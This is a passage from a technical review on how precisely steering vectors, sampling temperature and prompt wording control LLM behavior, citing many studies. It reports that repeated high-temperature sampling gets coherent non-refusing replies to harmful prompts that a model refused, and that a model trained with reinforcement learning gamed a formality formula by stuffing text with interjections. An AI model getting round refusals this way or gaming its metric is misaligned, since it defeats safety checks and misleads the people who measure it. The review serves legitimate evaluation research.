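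Braun concludes that better training data probably can't fix the unreliable behaviors. This is plausible for vectors added at one fixed layer, but using a fixed layer may be part of the problem. *Where to Steer* (2026) describes a method that chooses the layer separately for each input. In two models, it raised average steerability and the share of inputs that responded in the intended direction.

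### Which behaviors respond, and at what coefficient

Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviors in free text in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*). They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply expressed the behavior, from 0 to 100. For comparison, they told the same model to adopt the behavior.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
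|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge it needs to imitate a particular person. However, they describe a different ordering in the coefficient sweep, where character types and formatting reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner. They don't reconcile these results, so only the poor performance on public figures is clear.

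The best coefficient also varied across the 50 behaviors. Most weakened at higher coefficients, but a minority, mainly formatting behaviors, benefited from stronger steering.

The effect of a coefficient also depends on how much training data was used to make the vector. In Bas and Novak's tests with a vegan persona, vectors made from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors made from more examples kept improving at higher coefficients and took a higher coefficient to damage the text. This is probably because an average over few examples keeps a lot of the random variation between them, which makes the vector longer and disturbs the text without making it more vegan. Averaging over more examples reduces this variation. Although they show this for only one persona, an operator who adds training data will probably need a new coefficient, at least until the vector stops changing.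 In Braun's thesis, vectors made from 100 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with vectors made from 500 pairs for most behaviors.

Bas and Novak found no relationship between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples (the correlation was −0.05). This need not contradict Braun's result. d′ divides the gap by the spread within each group, so a wide gap still gives a low d′ if the spread is even larger.

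### Free text and its quality

In free text, even the average can move in the wrong direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports these average scores for three behaviors:

| Behavior | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose with a positive coefficient and fell with a negative one, and it fell about twice as far as it rose. Steering in either direction lowered refusal and raised hallucination. *Sweep Less, Steer More* warns that a judge can mistake the nonsense produced by strong steering for hallucination, so damaged text may account for part of that rise. The experimenters removed cases in which a reply never ended, but damaged replies that ended normally would have remained.

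Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, studied how steering damages text in a practical task, summarizing chat messages, news and scientific papers. They steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries by 13 models, at strengths from −5 to 5. When a small Llama model summarized news articles, the average sentiment score rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at 2, so the second unit of strength raised the score about twice as much as the first.

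In every model, steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially damaged the summaries. The models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, such as good news that was not in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. The invented facts are easy to miss because a false summary can still score well on sentiment. Models invented facts more often when the researchers steered sentiment than when they steered readability, which concerns style more than content.

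The safe range of steering strengths depended on both the property and the model. In Llama 8B, similarity to human-written summaries was stable for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but it dropped sharply once toxicity steering exceeded 1. Toxicity hardly increased below 2. Steering strong enough to make summaries more toxic also degraded the text, so steering alone could rarely produce summaries that were both fluent and toxic. The researchers attribute this to the model's safety training. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

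Adding a matching instruction to the prompt barely affected quality on its own, and it reduced the steering strength needed. In Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with such an instruction shifted sentiment about as far as 1.5 without it. An operator who edits the prompt after calibrating a coefficient may therefore have to recalibrate it.

### Side effects across 67 behaviors

The summarization study found only one clear side effect among its four properties. Steering toward toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering toward negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors changes the other 66 in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviors range from empathy and humor to refusing borderline requests.

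For each vector, the researchers first found the widest range of coefficients that left the text intact. They generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each of five coefficients within this range. A judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a line to the scores for behavior *j* against the coefficient for behavior *i*. The average of these slopes is entry Mᵢⱼ of a matrix whose rows are the steered behaviors and whose columns are the measured ones. They multiplied the slope by the width of the coefficient range to express a side effect in points on the judge's scale.

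The safe ranges differed widely between models, even though Ong and colleagues expressed each coefficient as a fraction of the typical activation length, which should make models easier to compare. The limits for different behaviors lay between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the smallest limit in Qwen was five times the largest in Gemma. Within these ranges, the response was close to a straight line. A statistical test detected curvature in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was small. Local calibration may therefore be feasible even though a coefficient from one model can't be reused in another.

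Not every vector changed its own behavior reliably. Of the 67 behaviors, 52 passed this test in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Side effects were common among the vectors that passed:

- Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior.
- The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points.
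- Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points in a smaller control experiment.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Many vectors made replies either terser or more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and explanation. Steering for something that seems unrelated to length may therefore make answers longer or shorter.

Side effects between two behaviors often depended on which one the operator steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Researchers often check for side effects by calculating the cosine between two steering vectors, but the cosine is the same whichever behavior they steer, so it can't predict both signs correctly for such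 a pair. The best variant of this check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal vector was no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

Ong and colleagues tried to forecast side effects without steering the model at all. From ordinary replies, they fitted a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. They also fitted a probe rⱼ for each behavior, a direction in the later layer's activations that tracks the judge's score for that behavior. The forecast is the dot product

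M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

W maps the steering vector forward through the network, and the probe gives the predicted change in behavior *j*. Swapping the steered and measured behaviors changes the calculation, so the two predictions can have opposite signs.

Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its improvement over the existing practice of using the plain cosine is smaller. In an appendix, the cosine got the sign right in 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods on matched cases was not statistically clear in any model. The new method's main advantages are that it ranks side effects better overall and covers behaviors with no working steering vector.

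The forecasts of how large side effects would be were poor. The affected behavior alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the steered behavior alone explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviors change easily whichever behavior the operator steers. Ranking behaviors by their average sensitivity identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, but someone must already have measured the matrix. Ong and colleagues do not offer calibrated sizes. The scores also need some caution, since one researcher's blind ratings agreed well with the judge's on only four of 15 important behaviors.

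### From an average effect to a single response

A steering vector can have a clearly positive average effect and still move many prompts the wrong way. Suppose its effects on individual prompts follow a normal distribution and a third of them are negative, about the share that Braun and colleagues found. The average effect is then 0.43 standard deviations above zero. In a test on 500 prompts, the standard error of the average is 1/√500, or about 0.045, standard deviations, so the average is nearly ten standard errors above zero. The chance that the vector moves the next prompt the wrong way is still one in three. Testing more prompts would give a more precise estimate of the average but wouldn't change that chance.

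An operator can use the average slope to predict the total change over many prompts if those prompts resemble the test prompts. A company that wants fewer flattering replies across a million conversations may need only this average. But the average depends on the mix of prompts. In the ten-prompt example, four responsive prompts gave an average slope of 0.5. With only two responsive prompts, the same model and vector would give an average slope of (2 × 2 − 8 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.

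Steering's effect is even less predictable for a single response than for a single prompt, because the model draws its tokens at random. Suppose steering raises the chance of flattery on a prompt from 50% to 60%, and an operator compares one steered reply with one unsteered reply. Only the steered reply will be flattering 30% of the time, and only the unsteered reply 20% of the time. So when the two replies differ, the comparison will wrongly suggest that steering reduces flattery in two cases out of five. To measure a coefficient's effect on a particular prompt, the operator has to generate many replies to it with and without steering.

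## What does sampling temperature change, and by how much?

A model's replies to the same prompt differ because the program draws each token at random, and temperature sets how random those draws are. Of the four controls, temperature has the best understood effect, which a formula gives exactly. But the formula describes the probabilities of single tokens, and operators care about whole replies.

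### The exact effect on a token

Temperature T divides every logit before the softmax:

p_T(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) writes the same rule in terms of probabilities: raise each token's original probability to the power 1/T, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. The rescaling treats all tokens alike, so for any two tokens a and b

p_T(a) / p_T(b) = (p₁(a) / p₁(b))^(1/T)

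T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If one token is nine times as likely as another at T = 1, it is three times as likely at T = 2 and 81 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

The ratio is exact, but the change in any one probability depends on how far apart the logits are. Here is the probability of the likeliest of three tokens:

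| Logits | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 and 0 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 8, 1 and 0 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 95% |

The first row resembles an open prompt, such as a request for the first word of a story, and the second resembles a question with one obvious answer. Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 lowers the top token's probability by 16 percentage points in the first case and by less than 5 in the second.

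Steering roughly adds a constant to the log-odds of a behavior, while temperature divides the log-odds of one token against another by T. In a choice between two tokens, raising T from 1 to 2 raises a probability of 1% to 9%, lowers one of 99% to 91%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Raising T moves every choice toward an even split rather than toward a particular behavior such as flattery or refusal, so whether a behavior becomes more or less common depends on how common it was before.

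With more than two tokens, raising the temperature can first increase the probability of the right answer and then decrease it. This happens, for example, when a model's most likely answer is wrong and has a logit of 5, the right answer has a logit of 4, and 1,000 nonsense tokens each have a logit of −4.

| | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 98.2% | 88.1% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
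| Right answer | 1.8% | 11.9% | 24.7% | 4.8% |
| All nonsense tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 87.4% |

As T rises, the right answer first gains probability from the wrong one, then loses it to nonsense. Many samplers avoid the nonsense in the last column by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw, which is called truncation. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. A temperature that produces gibberish without truncation can produce readable text with it.

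### From one token to a whole reply

Small changes in the probabilities at each token compound over a reply. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens and the logits at every position are 8, 1 and 0. The chance of drawing the top token every time is 88% at T = 1 but 0.9% at T = 2. At T = 2, the reply will therefore almost certainly depart somewhere from the greedy text, which always uses the top token, and every later token then depends on that departure.

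The exact rule about ratios doesn't hold for whole replies either. The probability of a reply at temperature T is the product, over its tokens, of p^(1/T) / Z, where Z is the sum used to rescale the probabilities at that position. Z depends on the preceding text, which differs once two replies diverge, so their Zs no longer cancel.

Raising the temperature can change a model's behavior much less than its wording, because many texts express the same behavior. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the greedy replies of seven models to 2,650 prompts with ten random samples at each of three temperatures. For prompts from one benchmark that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43% of its samples at T = 2 diverged from the greedy reply within the first four tokens, but 93% of all the T = 2 samples were still refusals. About half of the samples that diverged early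 opened with a differently worded refusal.

### Novelty and coherence

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested whether temperature is the creativity setting it is often described as. They had Llama 2-Chat 70B respond to the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Thirty-six people each rated five stories on five-point scales, judging novelty by comparison with the greedy story. Each unit of temperature raised novelty by 0.31 points and lowered coherence by 0.24 points, so across the whole range novelty rose by about 0.6 points and coherence fell by about half a point.

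These estimates are imprecise. The standard error of the novelty slope is 0.14, so a 95% interval for the change in novelty across the whole temperature range runs from about 0.1 to 1.2 points. Peeperkorn and colleagues also kept only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, because text quality quickly deteriorates otherwise, so the slopes describe the effect of temperature combined with that truncation.

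In newer experiments, the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026), novelty stayed fairly flat as temperature rose in several heavily aligned models, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but increased more in smaller or less aligned ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) used six models to simulate people answering surveys. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 increased its measure of the spread of answers from 0.81 to 1.09 for Qwen3.5-9B on the World Values Survey. For three of the six models, that measure never changed by more than 0.025.

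Training after the initial text-prediction stage could explain much of this. If it widens the gaps between logits, more positions resemble the second row of the first table, where temperature does little. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), instruction-tuned Qwen models wrote much less varied comments on news stories than the base models did, which fits this explanation.

### Accuracy

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models on 100 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and neither did GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question exam. Above a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at around 1.6. The paper's statistical test treats the scores at different temperatures as if they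 came from unrelated sets of questions, which makes small changes hard to detect.

Renze and Guven also looked closely at two of the ten subject areas and found that accuracy on individual problems differed significantly between temperatures, though the average stayed about the same. At T = 0, a model tends to get a question right on all ten attempts or on none, while at higher temperatures it gets some attempts right and some wrong.

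*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured the effect of temperature on each question separately. The study used four models and tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, usually drawing about 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question had one of two response curves. If the greedy answer was right, the success rate started at 100% and fell as temperature rose. If it was wrong, the success rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell, as in the table with the nonsense tokens. An average over both kinds of question can stay level because gains on one kind offset losses on the other.

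Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature differed between questions. The range of temperatures that gave at least half of a question's peak success rate narrowed slowly as questions got harder. When a model had several attempts and only one had to succeed, the best mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared once they chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts. An operator can therefore tune temperature for a workload without knowing the best value for each question.

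*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Renze and Guven's models did not produce long chains of reasoning before answering. In models that do, a low temperature risks "thinking loops", in which the model repeats nearly the same reasoning over and over. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes these loops and notes that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 to avoid them.

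*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with weights compressed to two bits each. In the 32-billion-parameter model, moving from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 cut the share of looping replies from 28.8% to 18.0% and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The same change did not help the 8-billion-parameter model, which looped in almost every reply and stayed at 16% to 17% accuracy.

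Even the direction of the effect can depend on whether a model reasons first. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature made little difference to two Gemma 4 models. As temperature rose, the other four did worse when they answered without reasoning, but gpt-oss-20b did better when it reasoned at medium effort. That improvement comes from a single model, though the loops could plausibly explain it.

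### Refusals and value judgments

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as flipping if its five replies at one temperature did not all get the same label:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
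|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so flips at T = 0 come from rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 more than quadrupled flips in Llama and increased them by about half in Qwen 3, where nearly all of the increase occurred by T = 0.3.

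Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of replies, although the two-token arithmetic would predict that such a rare outcome becomes more common as temperature rises. Larsen suggests that sampling at a higher temperature may produce less coherent replies that fail to engage with the request. An operator who tracked only the average would conclude that a higher temperature had made the models slightly safer, and would miss that their decisions on individual requests had become less predictable.

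Howard and colleagues raised the temperature as high as T = 2 and tracked only the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding. Between 84% and 98% of those refusals persisted, depending on the model and the set of prompts, averaging 92%. This measure ignores prompts that a model answers under greedy decoding but refuses at a higher temperature, so it can only fall from 100% and doesn't show whether refusals became rarer overall.

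The damage grows when a user can try repeatedly. At T = 2, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent reply that did not refuse in ten samples. If every prompt had lost 8% of its refusals to coherent answers, that share would have been about 57%. The observed share was lower because some of the lost refusals became incoherent text and the rest were probably concentrated on borderline prompts. Larsen found such a concentration in requests for copyrighted text, 89% of which got unstable decisions across the full set of temperatures.

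Other choices hardly change with temperature. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, compared T = 0 with each developer's recommended temperature in eleven models and found no statistically significant difference in any of them.

### Aiming at a measured quantity

Instead of choosing a temperature, an operator can choose a target for some property of the text and let the sampler adjust itself. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, did this for surprise, defined as −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token just drawn. A token with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3. Mirostat adjusts the k of top-k sampling, in four steps:

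1. The operator chooses a target surprise τ, and the algorithm sets an internal limit μ to 2τ.
2. Before each token, it estimates how steeply the probabilities fall from the likeliest token downward, and uses this and μ to calculate k.
3. It draws a token from the k likeliest and measures its surprise.
4. If the surprise was above τ, it lowers μ, which makes the next k smaller. If it was below, it raises μ.

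Mirostat is a form of feedback control, which corrects a setting by measuring its results. Basu and colleagues tested it on 200-token texts from GPT-2. With a fixed k or p, the average surprise varied considerably between texts made at the same setting. It also drifted within a text. Low settings led to increasingly predictable text and repetition, and high settings led to incoherence. Mirostat kept the average close to the target with little variation, as long as the target was below about 5. Raising the target further had no effect, because Mirostat can only remove unlikely tokens, and GPT-2's text had an average surprise of about 5 with none removed.

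Within that reachable range, Mirostat gives calibrated control over surprise, which is how unpredictable a text is to the model that wrote it, both for each text and on average. An operator can use surprise to get some idea of how repetitive a text will be, because the two were related in much the same way for every sampling method tested. Repetition of long phrases nearly vanished once surprise exceeded about 3. But surprise has no fixed relation to meaning. A refusal and a harmful answer can be equally predictable, as can a true statement and a false one, so an operator can hold surprise steady without knowing how much flattery or refusal the replies will contain.

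### What users may still set

For years, developers using commercial models could choose any temperature within a range. Renze and Guven report a range of 0 to 2 for GPT-4, and Amazon Web Services' *Request and Response* gives a range of 0 to 1 for Claude models that accept the setting. The default in both cases is 1. The three largest American AI companies have since removed the choice from many of their recent models.

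- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so their users can't set temperature at all. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it.
- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, and warns that some values cause an error. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* specifies that temperature must be 1 or unset.
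- Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on mathematics and reasoning. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, custom values have no effect, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

A setting that the system silently ignores is riskier than one that causes an error. A developer who sets temperature to 0 for consistency will still get replies from Gemini 3.6 Flash and may not notice that the setting does nothing. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can still choose any temperature.

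OpenAI and Anthropic instead let developers choose how much a model reasons, with levels such as low, medium and high. The level can also affect how much the answers vary. In *Silicon Samples*, raising reasoning effort from the default to high lowered the measure of spread by 0.07 to 0.17 in the two models tested, gpt-5.4-nano and gpt-oss-20b.

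## How precisely can the wording of a prompt set the strength of a behavior?

A developer who can no longer set the temperature can still write instructions, and so can any user. The effect of a word like "slightly" depends on how the model learned to use that word and on everything else in the prompt. There are four common ways to ask for an amount:

- Intensity words, such as "slightly" or "much", modify the name of the behavior.
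- Numbers place the request on a scale, such as 3 out of 10 for warmth.
- Emphasis, such as capitals, asterisks, repetition or the word "critical", makes an instruction more prominent without stating an amount.
- Named levels, such as Less or high, select one of a few options that a developer has defined.

### Intensity words and order

The strongest evidence that wording can produce ordered levels of intensity comes from work on personality. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for nine levels of each of five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness, by combining 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". Each prompt also contained one of 50 short biographies. The model then rated how well 300 statements from a personality questionnaire described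 it, which gave a score from 1 to 5 for each trait.

In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80. Four of the models also wrote social media posts, and separate software estimated the personality expressed in them. The average rank correlation between those estimates and the requested level was between 0.68 and 0.82. The weakest single correlation was 0.47, for openness in Google's Flan-PaLM 540B.

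A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the nine levels produced scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 3.0, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9 and 5.0. The rank correlation would be a perfect 1, although the two middle steps account for 3.4 of the 4 points. These results therefore show that graded wording is a good ordinal control, in Stevens's sense, but not whether equal steps in wording produce equal changes in behavior.

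The same wording, such as "extremely", also changed scores much more in some models than in others. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 points in Mistral 7B Instruct.

Asking for several traits at once narrowed the range further. When the prompt set only agreeableness, the median score of the small Flan-PaLM 8B ranged from 2.37 to 4.12. When the prompt also set the other four traits, it ranged from 2.88 to 3.52. Setting several traits worked better in the largest models, but in all of them prompts controlled five traits less well than one. An instruction that an operator has tested alone may have a weaker effect in a long system prompt.

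### Words chosen for a particular amount

To set a behavior to a particular strength, an operator has to know which phrase produces it. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for phrases that would produce ten evenly spaced intensities of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. They measured conciseness by counting words. For the other four, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of replies and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

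For each model and attribute, the researchers tried 20 candidate phrases on a separate set of questions and kept the ten that performed best overall on accuracy, consistency and relevance. They also tested phrases chosen using only the other models, and a single list used for every attribute, from "extremely not" through "a little bit" to "extremely". The table gives GPT-4's average distance from the target intensities, so lower is better.

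| Attribute | Phrases chosen for GPT-4 | Phrases chosen using other models | One list for every attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

Across six models and five attributes, phrases borrowed from other models did worse in 26 of the 30 combinations. A phrase that produced more formality than another phrase in one model could even produce less in a different model.

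The models in this study, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, are long out of date, and newer ones may respond more similarly to a phrase like "somewhat formal". But the method doesn't depend on the model. The researchers measured each phrase's effect and chose phrases accordingly, which is a simple form of calibration. It worked well for the average reply and less well for individual replies. Even with phrases chosen for GPT-4, the intensity of replies varied across questions by more than the average error for all five attributes.

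Zhou and colleagues also compared prompting with representation engineering, a form of activation steering, in the three models where they could do both. Prompting came closer to the target intensities in 12 of 15 comparisons, even though representation engineering has a continuous coefficient, which offers more possible settings than a list of phrases.

### Error along the request and across it

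When someone asks for a slightly harder text and gets a much more formal one, a score for difficulty alone misses most of what went wrong. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, by Trenton Chang and three colleagues, separates the two kinds of error geometrically. The researchers scored texts on four attributes using fixed formulas:

- reading difficulty, from the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word
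- formality, from the mix of parts of speech (nouns and adjectives raise it, pronouns and verbs lower it)
- diversity of vocabulary
- length in words

Each attribute was scaled from 0 to 1, so every text was a point in a four-dimensional space. There were 2,048 rewriting tasks, made by setting 32 goals for each of 64 texts, which included news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels. Each goal was to change three attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and keep the fourth unchanged. The prompt used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between.

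Call the original text z₀, the goal z\* and the model's rewrite ẑ. The three measures are

steering error = ‖z\* − ẑ‖

miscalibration = (the part of z\* − ẑ along the requested direction) / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (the part of z\* − ẑ at right angles to it) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration divides by the size of the requested change, and orthogonality, the measure of side effects, divides by the size of the actual change. All three measures are based only on size, so none can be negative.

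With two attributes, we can picture this as a map where east means harder to read and north means more formal. A user asks for a harder text with the same formality, and the goal is 0.4 east of the start. The rewrite lands 0.2 east and 0.15 north of the start. It falls 0.2 short of the goal in the eastward direction, so miscalibration is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Its straight-line distance from the start is 0.25 and its northward movement is 0.15, so orthogonality is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. The steering error is its distance from the goal, which is also 0.25.

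Suppose a better model moves in the same slanted direction but twice as far, landing 0.4 east and 0.3 north. Miscalibration falls to zero, because the text is exactly as hard to read as the user wanted. Orthogonality is still 0.6, but the steering error has risen to 0.3. So a model can get better at judging how much to change the text and still end up further from what the user asked for.

In the experiment, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly improved with size. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, at 0.718, so its typical rewrite moved in a direction at least 46 degrees away from the one requested. The models clearly responded to the requests, but not accurately. Llama-3.3-70B's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the four attributes at random.

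Many side effects followed a pattern. For example, when Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for texts that were harder to read, without mentioning formality, the texts also became more formal. The model's median steering error was 0.404 when a request matched this tendency, as in "harder to read and more formal", and 0.535 when a request went against it, as in "harder to read and less formal".

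These figures depend partly on how large a change the researchers decided each wording should produce. On their scale, a request for a "longer" text, without a modifier, means about 290 to 720 extra words, whatever the original length, so doubling a 100-word message would count as too small a change. The researchers grouped the results into the same bands as the modifiers, which reduces the effect of small differences, but they acknowledge that some miscalibration will remain because a model has no access to their scale. This problem affects the side-effect measurements less, because "the same formality" doesn't require deciding how large a change to expect.

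The formulas also only approximate what readers notice. When a small judge model compared originals with rewrites, its judgments matched the formulas' results 73% of the time for formality and 67% of the time for vocabulary diversity. Some of the measured side effects may be too subtle for a reader to notice.

The newest models tested, such as GPT-4.1, date from April 2025. Current models are much more capable, so their errors may well be smaller. In this experiment, though, larger and newer models improved mainly at judging amounts, so side effects may not have shrunk as much.

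### Rewording, resampling and retraining

Chang and colleagues tested whether better prompts would help on Llama-3.1-8B. Their standard prompt included a warning not to change anything else about the text. Replacing this warning with concrete suggestions, such as combining short sentences, cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The warning had probably kept the model from fully making the changes the user wanted. No version of the prompt came close to eliminating side effects. Stating the target as a number from 1 to 10 instead of in words brought only minor improvements. The model still had to relate "7" to an amount of formality, and the prompt didn't explain how the researchers measured formality.

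Another remedy is to generate several rewrites and keep the one closest to the goal. With four attempts, the median steering error of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The small model could therefore produce more accurate rewrites than it usually did. But each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, and the method works only if the operator can measure how close each attempt comes to the goal.

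The researchers also retrained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, using a simpler task with only reading difficulty and formality. Each request changed one of the two. They trained one version to reduce the whole steering error, and two others to reduce only miscalibration or only side effects. These are averages over 1,024 requests about texts that were not in the training data:

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
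|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for few side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Rewarding one kind of accuracy made the other worse. The model rewarded only for the right amount had more than twice the side effects of the original. Rewarding a model only for avoiding side effects almost eliminated them, but its miscalibration rose to 1.463. On average, it did worse in the requested direction than if it had returned each text unchanged, which gives a miscalibration of exactly 1.

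Training on the whole error worked best, and the model learned some sensible techniques. One request was to make an informal story more formal but easier to read. The original model chose longer words, which made the text harder to read. The trained model also chose longer words but compensated by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5.

Other techniques exploited the formula for the formality score. To make a news story less formal, the trained model filled it with adverbs and interjections, raising interjections from 0.1% of the words to 7.4%. This lowers the score, but it probably isn't the style most users have in mind.

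Chang and colleagues also report that training nearly closed the gap in average side-effect scores between requests that follow the link between difficulty and formality and requests that go against it. The gap fell from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because scores on the easier requests worsened from 0.216 to 0.322. Scores on the harder requests barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317. Training made side effects more equal across the two kinds of request but did not reduce them overall.

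### Emphasis

Capitals and asterisks, if they work, make a model give more weight to some of the text, but they don't specify how strong a behavior should be. The change in weight happens partly through attention, which each layer of a transformer uses to draw information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a score for each earlier token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, so more weight on one passage means less on the rest.

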